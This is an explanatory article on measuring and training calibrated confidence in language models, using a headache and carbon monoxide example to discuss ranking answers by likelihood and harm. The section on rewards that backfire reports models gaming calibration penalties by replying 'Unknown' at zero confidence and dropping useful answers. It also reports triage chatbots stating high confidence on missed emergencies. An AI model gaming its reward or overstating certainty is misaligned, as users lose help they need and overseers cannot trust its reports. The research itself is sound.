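Models tend to state their confidence in high, round figures. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that models mostly state confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. This may be partly because a prompt for one answer doesn't lead the model to consider others. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a model asked for a single number can focus on the answer it already favours.

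Recent models vary a great deal in how well they estimate their confidence. The table gives results from *ConfidenceBench* (2026) for six models from 2025 and 2026. The last column shows the Brier score each model would get if it gave its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, calculated from its accuracy in the table.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for a constant figure |
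|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The first four models' confidence figures helped show which answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were no more useful than saying with every answer that it is right 69% of the time, and Flash-Lite's were less useful than a fixed figure of that kind. A human tester had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than any of the models.

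A model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy on one test may not do as well on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as question-answering agents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90–100, with an average of about 98, but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did better, with an average confidence of 94.5 and an accuracy of 94.8% in its top confidence band, though its accuracy there fell to 88.9% in a harder version where the evidence was buried. On logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The stated confidence of weaker models was usually off by 70 to 90 percentage points.

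### Asking for several answers with a probability each

A prompt can instead ask for every plausible answer and a probability for each. For the headache, it might tell the model to list the possible main causes, plus "none of the above", and give each a probability so that the total is 1. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared this kind of prompt with two simpler ones, one asking for a single answer with a confidence and the other for two answers with a probability each. The table shows the results on open-ended questions, some of which asked for a diagnosis from a medical case.

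| Model | Measure | One answer | Two answers | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | ECE | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| | AUROC | 0.679 | 0.705 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ECE | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |
| | AUROC | 0.712 | 0.671 | 0.731 |
| Qwen3-4B | ECE | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| | AUROC | 0.645 | 0.640 | 0.681 |

The accuracy of the answers hardly changed, so the gain came from better confidence estimates. Most of the gain was in calibration. The models became much less overconfident but only a little better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

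Both special instructions in the prompt helped. Without the rule that the figures must add up to 1, GPT-4.1's ECE rose from 0.100 to 0.175. (In an example Wang and colleagues give of the two-answer prompt, the probabilities add up to 110%.) Rescaling the figures afterwards reduced the ECE to 0.125 but also reduced the AUROC, to 0.674. The "None of the above" option mattered most for the small Qwen model. Without that option, the model had to divide all the probability among the answers it had generated, so its ECE rose to 0.501. The method can fail where the possible answers are hard to foresee. *Hearsay or Fact?* reports that on competition maths problems, the method gave Qwen3-4B a worse ECE and Brier score than asking for a single confidence.

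In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a very similar prompt for a different purpose, which is to stop models from giving the same reply every time. Their prompt asks for several responses "with their corresponding probabilities". When asked directly to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered California 95 times out of 100. With the new prompt, it gave California five times and named 20 different states.

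In that example, the probabilities cannot be chances of being correct, because one output gives California 0.25, Alaska 0.17, Maine 0.15, Vermont 0.12 and South Dakota 0.11, even though all five are states and so correct. The main prompt defines the probability as how likely a response is "relative to the full distribution", meaning among everything the model might have written. The researchers compared the probabilities with how often each state appears in a collection of about 900 million web documents, and the two matched fairly well.

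In the headache list, a figure of this kind could be high for dehydration because many web pages mention it, and too high for carbon monoxide because safety campaigns write about it so often. Neither figure helps the user work out what is causing this headache. A figure labelled "confidence" may not measure the chance of being correct either. *Verbalized Sampling* tries seven definitions of the figure, and it defines "confidence" as how typical a response is. The paper used the figures to get more varied responses, and no definition was consistently better for that. A developer who wants the chance of being correct has to ask for that in the prompt and then check the figures against known answers.

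### Correcting the figures on questions with known answers

A developer can adjust the figures, whatever their source, using questions whose answers are known. Suppose the developer draws 20 replies to each of 1,000 such questions and finds that groups with a share of about 55% are right only 40% of the time. The system should then show 40% for dehydration. If groups with a 30% share are right 25% of the time and groups with a 15% share 10% of the time, poor sleep becomes 25% and caffeine withdrawal 10%. The corrected figures add up to 75%, leaving 25% for causes that the model did not name. The raw shares added up to 100%, so they left no room for other causes.

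The correction is an estimate. If 100 of the groups had a share near 55%, the 40% would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The developer also has to test the correction on questions that weren't used to fit it.

Kumaran and colleagues corrected token probabilities with a method called temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score for each option, then converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a constant greater than 1 before this conversion brings the probabilities closer together. For GPT-4o, the constant that worked best on 1,000 separate questions was 4.1. If one of four options has a probability of 0.99 and the other three share the rest equally, this constant lowers the 0.99 to 0.57. After correction, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.046.

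Correction could lower GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence score from 98 to 82, but almost every answer would then have a score of 82. Rodriguez and Rohrbach similarly argue that when models keep writing 0.8 or 0.9, the scores are too coarse to rank the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones a cautious user needs to choose among.

### Do models use an internal confidence signal?

A chatbot that states a confidence figure might only be imitating how people talk about certainty. If a model's behaviour also depends on an internal measure of confidence, there is more reason to think a system could read that measure and show it to users. Kumaran and colleagues tested for this dependence by looking at when models decline to answer.

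Researchers first recorded each model's confidence when it had to choose one of four options. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, not to answer, and told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7%. Its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of which questions it would decline than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant information. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline. Its chance of answering rose gradually with confidence, however, and confidence alone left most of the variation in its choices unexplained.

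To test whether the signal causes Gemma 3 27B to decline questions, the researchers also changed it directly. They averaged the model's internal activations over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages as the model processed new questions. Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions without this change, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

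This is strong evidence that the activations control whether Gemma answers, but weaker evidence that they represent confidence in the answer. The researchers sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the best option and the probability of declining, so the difference they added may include a plain tendency to decline. By their analysis, 67% of the effect came from shifting probability between answering and declining, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

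Kumaran and colleagues then told models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated level. The models declined to answer more often as the level rose, but did not follow it exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it still declined half the time at a required level of 46%. Gemma mostly did not follow the first version of the instruction, and the researchers tried 20 rewordings to find one that it followed.

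In all four models, the grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain" helped to predict when the model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. The grades correlated only weakly with token probabilities, at about 0.3 to 0.4, so they don't simply copy them. They were also worse than token probabilities at predicting whether an answer was right. Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted both measures fairly well but distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.59.

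### Where the estimates fail

Sampling twenty replies takes about twenty times as much computation as generating one, and comparing every pair for meaning takes 190 comparisons, each in both directions. A system would need 149 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives 2% of the time. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes small classifiers that estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations, which takes less computation than sampling. Listing the answers in one response also takes less computation. Puri and colleagues found that a model trained to list three diagnoses with confidences used 510 tokens on average, while three separate responses from a model trained to give one diagnosis used 1,378.

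When a question can have several correct answers, each answer needs its own probability. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models that divide a total probability of 1 among the options in a list. When several options were correct, the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities given to correct options averaged 55 to 74 percentage points. The division was uneven even when the list contained five identical copies of a correct option. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3 to 9 percentage points, or 8 to 18 if the many options rated below 10% are left out. If the user with the headache asked which causes could be contributing, instead of which was the main one, each cause would need a separate figure. Confidence is even harder to estimate for requests for advice, because there may be no correct answer to compare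 the model's answer with. A high share for "exercise more" shows that the model often suggests it.

Every method that relies on disagreement between replies misses consistent errors, like those GPT-4.1 made on Ding's science questions, because twenty identical wrong replies have an entropy of zero. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a strong error detector across tasks, but *BEACON* (2026), which proposes a rival method, measured an AUROC of only 0.595 for it on its own test set. Combining semantic entropy with 30 other signals raised the AUROC to 0.825.

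Calibration can also disappear when the questions change. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, instruction-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on primary-school maths problems and overconfident on harder, mostly competition-level ones. A correction fitted to the first set would raise their confidence figures and so worsen the overconfidence on the second. The same could happen if a developer fitted a correction to trivia or exam questions and applied it to health advice. To calibrate the headache list properly, the developer would need records of similar users for whom doctors later confirmed the cause of the headache, and only about 20 in 1,000 of those users would have had a carbon monoxide leak.

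## Can a model be trained to state a reliable confidence for every answer?

A developer can train a model to state a confidence with each answer, using a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence. Unlike prompting, sampling, or correcting the model's figures afterwards, this changes the model itself. The hard part is choosing the reward, because reinforcement learning can also teach the model to raise it in ways the developer overlooked.

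### A reward for honest confidence

A *scoring rule* converts a stated confidence and an outcome into a penalty. It is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. The Brier score is proper, but the absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average absolute difference of 0.48, while stating 1 gives 0.40, so training with this penalty would push the model to claim certainty.

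Researchers also use the logarithmic score, which is proper too. If q is the stated confidence, the penalty is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 0.99 confidence receives a penalty of 4.6, compared with 0.98 under the Brier score, and this penalty grows without limit as q approaches 1.

A proper scoring rule alone encourages a chatbot to state its confidence honestly, but not to give good answers. A chatbot that attributes a headache to dehydration, with an honest confidence of 0.5, receives an average Brier penalty of 0.25. It would receive no penalty for attributing the headache to the phase of the moon with a confidence of 0.

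Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding a reward for being right. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

Reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the score for each stated confidence, and the average score for the answer "dehydration", which is the main cause half the time.

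| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average for dehydration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The model gets the highest average reward by stating its honest confidence. For an answer with probability p of being right, that reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which gives 0.25 for dehydration, 0.09 for poor sleep and 0 for the moon. Since p² rises with p, the most likely answer always gets the highest average reward, and the calibration term gives the model no reason to choose a less likely one. Damani and colleagues prove that the same holds for any bounded proper scoring rule, provided the reward for being right is large enough. It does not hold for the logarithmic score, which is unbounded.

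### What RLCR achieved

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that came with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed some or all of the relevant evidence from the text for two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained another copy for correctness alone to compare with the first, and repeated the comparison on maths problems.

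| Test questions | Reward in training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths, after training on maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Accuracy barely changed, as the theory predicts. The confidence figures from the model trained only for correctness were useless for separating right answers from wrong ones, while RLCR's were moderately useful. The fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 overstates the improvement. RLCR's Brier score on those questions was 0.21 (lower is better), and a model of the same accuracy that stated 62% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.24.

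RLCR models also write a short analysis of what could be wrong before they state their confidence, but the reward improved calibration more than this analysis did. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model reached an ECE of 0.09 and used fewer than half as many tokens as it did with the analysis.

Another option is to train a separate model to predict whether answers are right. This separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did on maths (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67), but worse on the six other datasets (0.58 against 0.68). It also doubles the number of large models to train and run.

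RLCR scores one answer at a time, so it does not check whether the model's confidence in different answers to the same question is consistent. Damani and colleagues sampled repeated answers to the same question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. It stayed near 1 on the kind of question used in training but went above 1 on other kinds, so the model could still be confident in two answers that contradict each other.

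### A confidence for each answer in a list

Puri and colleagues extended the method to lists. In Multi-Answer RLCR, the model reasons once, then writes K different answers with a confidence for each:

Reward = number of correct answers − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − correctᵢ)²

The number of correct answers rewards coverage, meaning that the list includes what it should. The rest is the average Brier penalty.

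For the underweight patient who was coughing up blood, the trained model gave tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. The table compares the model's figures with an overconfident set, assuming that exactly one diagnosis is right and that the model's figures are the true chances.

| Stated confidences | Reward if tuberculosis is right | Reward if either of the others is right | Average reward |
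|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.753 | 0.78 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.428 | 0.655 |

Overstating the chance of the most likely diagnosis raises the reward when that diagnosis is right, but this happens only 40% of the time, and the reward falls by more in the other cases. Making the chances too equal lowers the reward much less. A model that gave each diagnosis a one-third chance would receive a reward of 0.778, almost as much as with the true figures. When the true chances are this close, ignoring the differences lowers the reward only slightly, so the reward does little to teach a model to notice them.

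The researchers' medical dataset gives each patient a list of plausible conditions and counts any of them as correct, so it doesn't fit the assumption that exactly one diagnosis is right. The list for one patient with these symptoms has nine entries, including all three diagnoses above. A confidence of 0.40 for tuberculosis therefore estimates the chance that tuberculosis is on the list, not the chance that the patient has it.

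The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers, with and without the calibration term. To test whole lists, they compared the confidence that a list contained at least one correct answer with how often it did. When only one answer can be right, that confidence is the sum of the three answers' confidences, q₁ + q₂ + q₃. When several can be right, it is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃), which gives 0.71 for the example. The table also compares the first answer in the list with the answer from single-answer RLCR.

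| Measure | Training | Medical diagnosis | Coding | Hard trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE for the whole list | Multi-answer, no calibration term | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| | Multi-Answer RLCR | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| ECE for the first answer | Single-answer RLCR | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| | Multi-Answer RLCR | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy of the first answer | Single-answer RLCR | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
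| | Multi-Answer RLCR | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The calibration term worked very well on diagnosis and helped on coding, though an error of 0.26 is still large. It made almost no difference on the trivia questions, which again lacked some of the evidence. Puri and colleagues found that the model kept making its three confidences add up to 1, as if the right answer were certain to be in the list, when it was there about 27% of the time.

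The reward did favour lower figures. If the true chances are 0.15, 0.07 and 0.05, stating 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 instead lowers the reward by about 0.07 per question. But reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already tries, and the researchers attribute the failure to too little exploration. Their format rules for these questions forbade totals above 1 but did not prompt for totals below 1. The "none of the above" line in Wang and colleagues' prompt might help.

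The first answer in a list was also less accurate on diagnosis, right 43% of the time against 55% for the model trained to give a single answer. The single-answer model is therefore better for someone who will act on one diagnosis, but the list is better for someone who wants to know the alternatives. The list contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 in three separate replies from the single-answer model and 0.49 when that model was simply asked for three diagnoses. The researchers also trained models to give longer lists, of up to five answers, but those models did not state confidences.

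### When the reward backfires

Small changes to the training reward can make a model's answers much less accurate. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a small Qwen model trained with many different rewards. The table shows the model's accuracy on questions with missing evidence, sorted by difficulty.

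| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus the logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the penalty changes the average reward for an honest answer from p² to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. The model then does better by replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic penalty, this happens when p is below about 0.65. As expected, accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions. Users might welcome some of these replies as honest admissions of ignorance, but the model also stopped offering guesses that would have been useful with a good confidence figure. The doubled penalty did almost no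 harm on one set of maths problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

RLCR's reward can be derived from the exam scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above a threshold t. Stating a confidence of c is equivalent to answering in every exam whose threshold is below c and abstaining in the rest. Averaging the scores over all thresholds, with a weight of 2(1 − t), gives RLCR's reward, which is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Other weights give other proper scoring rules, some of which penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues found that models' errors generally shifted in the direction the weights favoured, so a developer can choose whether to risk more overconfidence or more underconfidence.

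*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains models with abstention thresholds. On hard maths problems, the trained models gave rapidly fewer wrong answers as the threshold rose, and with no threshold they were as accurate as a model trained for correctness. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) objects that a stated confidence still needs an outside rule to turn it into a decision. It trains models to answer only if they meet a confidence level given in the prompt, and otherwise to abstain. That suits software that must act without a person. When a chatbot lists possible causes, the reader makes the decision, and two readers with different amounts at stake can use the same stated confidence differently.

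### Comparing confidence across questions

Models trained with RLCR still tend to state their confidence in round numbers. In theory the Brier penalty should correct this, but stating 0.90 when the true probability is 0.85 raises the average penalty by only 0.0025, which noise in training can easily hide. Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that scoring each confidence only against whether that answer was correct pushes the numbers towards the extremes and teaches the model little about how likely its answers are relative to each other.

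The training method CARE pools 384 answers to several questions and sorts them by confidence. It finds the lowest cut-off that keeps the error rate among the answers above it within a chosen limit, then rewards right answers above the cut-off and wrong ones below it. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, a right answer at 0.7 gets a reward of 0.04, and a right answer at 0.3 gets a penalty of 0.04. Extra rewards encourage the model to use a wider range of confidence scores.

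The researchers measured the share of questions a system could answer, starting with its most confident answers, while keeping errors among them to 5%. On maths, this share rose from 0.8% with RLCR to 42.4% with CARE, at the same accuracy. When they trained on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on other subjects, it rose from 12.3% to 23.6%. Without the reward based on the cut-off, the maths share was 16.3%, so a wider range of numbers explains only part of the gain. Results were less consistent for a smaller Google model, Gemma 4 E2B, whose share on maths reached only 0.7%.

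A better ranking helps someone decide which answers to check, but CARE's main reward doesn't require a score of 0.73 to mean a 73% chance of being correct. A developer who wanted to show the score would have to calibrate it first.

### Long answers with many claims

A page of advice has no single answer to score, so Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, scored what a reader could learn from the page. They first had Llama 2 7B, an early open model, write many paragraphs on each topic. A stronger model merged these into one paragraph that expressed more confidence in claims that had appeared more often, and Llama learned to imitate the merged paragraphs.

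In the next stage, reinforcement learning, Llama wrote a paragraph on the topic of a trivia question, and a simulated reader used it to give a probability to each possible answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the right answer. The logarithmic score is safe in this design because the model can't choose what the reader will be asked. A paragraph of deliberate nonsense leaves the reader with almost no probability on the right answer and earns a very low score.

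Both simulated and human readers gave better-calibrated answers after reading the trained model's paragraphs than after reading those from a version trained for factual accuracy, and the accuracy of their answers was similar or better. The trained model also stated its confidence in biographies, which it had not been trained on. In one about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, it stated 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, 50% confidence that he had designed cars for Williams, Benetton and Lotus, and uncertainty about whether he came from Ireland or Scotland. The version trained for accuracy gave a birth year and a dated career history with no sign of doubt. Band and colleagues attribute some of their model's higher accuracy on biographies to less precise claims, which are easier to get right but tell the reader less.

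In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' *LoVeC* (2025), the model instead adds a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with web pages, and the first model receives a logarithmic reward for scores that match the fact-checker's verdict. It may write false sentences as long as it gives them low scores. The model could therefore learn the same trick as in Tan and colleagues' experiments, but the researchers also rewarded informative writing and found no loss of length or factual accuracy.

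Before this training, Llama 3 8B's confidence scores on biographies had almost no relation to which sentences were accurate (rank correlation 0.01). Training raised the correlation to 0.69 and cut the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.10. A method that compares repeated samples already achieved a correlation of 0.64, so the trained model's advantage was mainly in calibration and speed. It took about a twentieth of the time. Combining the two methods raised the correlation by about five more points. Replacing GPT-4o as the fact-checker with a copy of the model being trained makes the method cheaper, and the results were slightly worse but still beat sampling. The model learns to predict the fact-checker's verdicts, so its scores can only be as good as those verdicts.

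*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model in separate stages to state its confidence in each individual claim. It first teaches the model to match confidence to correctness, then rewards factual accuracy using only the words of the claims, so the model can't improve its factual score by adjusting its stated confidence.

### Advice without an answer key

All of these methods require checking whether an answer was right, which is eventually possible for some requests for advice. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system on hospital records of patients with one of four abdominal diseases. The system names the most likely disease with a confidence from 0 to 10, decides whether to order another test, and revises the diagnosis and confidence when the result arrives. A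 logarithmic reward compares each confidence with the diagnosis in the record, so the system can practise stating its confidence with different amounts of information about the same patient. Comparable records would be hard to collect from a chatbot's users, because people whose headache goes away seldom report the cause.

A language model can also judge whether a response is correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the judge was calibrated on about a hundred labelled examples and then estimated the probability that each response was correct, without seeing the answer key. A small Qwen model trained on maths with that probability as its reward came within 0.1 percentage points of the 76.9% accuracy of one trained with the answer key. However, the experiment trained the model to answer correctly, not to state its confidence, and it used maths, where the labels are undisputed. Labels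 for advice would have to come from people. A judge calibrated on doctors' opinions would give a useful estimate of how likely a doctor is to approve of the advice, but not of how likely the advice is to work.

A model can't be trained to state a calibrated confidence on questions of taste or values, such as whether to take a job, because there is no correct answer to check its confidence against. It can still be trained to state its confidence in the factual claims within such advice, such as typical salaries in the field. A reader may then take high confidence in those claims as support for the recommendation itself, which has no confidence score.

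Like faithful wording, confidence scores for separate sentences can fail to answer the user's question. A perfectly trained *LoVeC* model would put a high score beside every bullet in the headache list, because each correctly names a possible cause. Multi-Answer RLCR comes closer to what the user needs, because it scores rival answers to the same question.

But its coverage reward favours likely answers. If the headache list has three places, the best choice is dehydration, poor sleep and caffeine withdrawal. That list includes the main cause 95% of the time and, with accurate confidences, earns an average reward of 0.75. Replacing caffeine withdrawal with the leak cuts these figures to 82% and 0.66. Training would therefore remove the leak from the list. To keep it, a developer would have to reward something besides correctness.

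## How should answers be ordered when the likeliest is not the most important?

A chatbot needs to estimate the harm that would follow if the user missed a carbon monoxide leak in order to keep the leak in the headache list and decide where it belongs. Confidence figures can't replace that estimate. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked chatbots to choose one of four levels of urgency for each case and rate their confidence in the choice. Of the 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots placed at a less urgent level.

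### Weighing likelihood against harm

The expected loss from missing an answer is its probability multiplied by the harm of missing it. Suppose missing a harmless cause does 1 unit of harm, such as a few more days of headaches, and missing a leak does 1,000.

| Cause | Probability | Harm if missed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide leak | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Dehydration | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 |
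| Poor sleep | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Caffeine withdrawal | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |

The leak, the least likely cause, now comes first. Dehydration would overtake it only if the leak's probability fell below 0.05%, so the order doesn't depend on an exact figure. At the 0.62% that Jarman and colleagues measured in emergency patients, the leak still scores 6.2. A cut-off by likelihood alone is more sensitive to the exact figure. In one experiment, *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) prompted a model to include every diagnosis with a probability above 1%. That rule would include a leak at 2% but omit one at 0.62%.

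A large expected loss justifies a check only if the check costs less than it saves. Doctors have a tool for this, the threshold model, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced in 1975. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain, treatment makes sense when the probability of disease is above

1 / (1 + B/H)

where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The formula also works for a check. If asking about a leak costs the user 0.1 units of time and worry, H is 0.1, B is 999.9 and the threshold is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two medical extremes: doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, but they want near-certainty before they start chemotherapy.

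This calculation assumes a check that always finds the leak. In Jarman and colleagues' study, the four screening questions flagged only 11 of 21 patients with raised carbon monoxide levels, and 36% of the other patients. At those rates, reassuring answers to all four questions would lower a 2% chance of a leak only to about 1.5%, and the leak would still come first, with a score of 15. The questions may work better than that, because blood levels of the gas fall after a person leaves the house. The first two questions alone led gas engineers to 14 of the 22 homes where they found carbon monoxide or a suspect appliance. Even so, when the answers are reassuring, a chatbot should advise the user to fit an alarm rather than say there is no leak.

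### The danger of crying wolf

Many symptoms have a long list of rare but serious causes. If answers are ranked by probability times harm, ten causes that each have a probability of 0.001 and a harm of 1,000 will each score 1 and come before dehydration, the likely answer, even though together they explain only 1% of cases. A user who has to read ten frightening items first may panic or learn to skip the warnings.

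Web search has already had this problem. In *Cyberchondria*, White and Horvitz counted how often pages that mentioned headaches also mentioned each of three causes. Brain tumours accounted for 3% of these mentions in a broad sample of the web and 26% in the top ten results of a general search engine. About 1 in 10,000 people in the United States develop a brain tumour each year. White and Horvitz also describe people who treat the order of search results as a diagnosis. If a chatbot lists the leak first without explaining why, a user could likewise think it is the most likely cause.

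The evidence on how much anxiety this causes is weaker. *Use of Web-Based Health Services* reports that 38.4% of the people White and Horvitz surveyed said searching for health information had made them more anxious, but all the respondents worked at Microsoft. *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum* reports that, in 5.3% of medical queries in the search logs, people went from searching for common symptoms to searching for serious illnesses, but it was impossible to tell from the logs whether they were worried or just curious.

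Chatbots often err towards alarm too. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 real requests for advice, ten times each. The models had to choose between emergency care, an ordinary visit to a doctor and self-care. The best model was right 74% of the time. Of the 217 wrong answers GPT-5.2 gave in its reasoning mode, 216 were too urgent. Using the least urgent of a model's ten replies to each request raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on average. However, only two of the 45 requests involved emergencies, so missing one would barely have lowered the measured accuracy.

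Accuracy is also the wrong measure for such a trade-off, because it counts all errors equally. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, a prompt modelled on how people recognise familiar situations raised the share of self-care cases that models identified from 13.4% to 29.8%, but lowered the share of emergencies they identified from 100% to 98%. With equal numbers of both kinds of case, the new prompt would be better only if a missed emergency were less than about eight times as harmful as a needless visit.

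Other tests have found the opposite error. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) studied a health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, all involving either an asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes, the tool told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once. It also gave overly urgent advice in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases.

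Part of the result may depend on the test's format, which required an answer of one of four letters. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same emergencies to six other models. With the original format, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough. When the models answered patient-style messages in their own words, the figure was 50%, but all the answers judged not urgent enough recommended care the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". These studies show that a developer can't assume a model will convey the right urgency, though they do not establish that chatbots generally convey too much or too little.

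### Separate labels for "most likely" and "check first"

Multiplying harm by probability already addresses part of the objection about alarm. A brain tumour with a probability of 0.0001 and a harm of 1,000 has an expected loss of only 0.1, lower than that of caffeine withdrawal. Worry is also a harm, so a developer can add it to the burden of checking and raise the threshold for a warning.

A threshold can depend on more than harm. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), which tests models on records of emergency patients with chest pain, counts dangerous misses separately from other errors. A diagnosis counts as dangerous if it often kills quickly when untreated, its treatment depends on speed, and the emergency department can confirm it or rule it out with a test. A carbon monoxide leak meets all three conditions. A cause that nobody can test for, or for which a week's delay makes no difference,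 may be worth mentioning but not listing first.

The items that pass can go under their own label. A reply that says "most likely: dehydration" and "check first: carbon monoxide" gives the user both orders, so the first position doesn't have to show both likelihood and importance. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* similarly recommends that doctors ask which diagnosis they must not miss as well as which one best explains the findings. It adds that nobody has yet shown that this practice by itself reduces diagnostic error. Emergency doctors go further and start with the worst case, a habit that *How to think like an emergency care provider* describes as almost a hallmark of their work. But they can examine the patient and order tests within minutes, while a chatbot's user may have nobody there to help when the warning appears.

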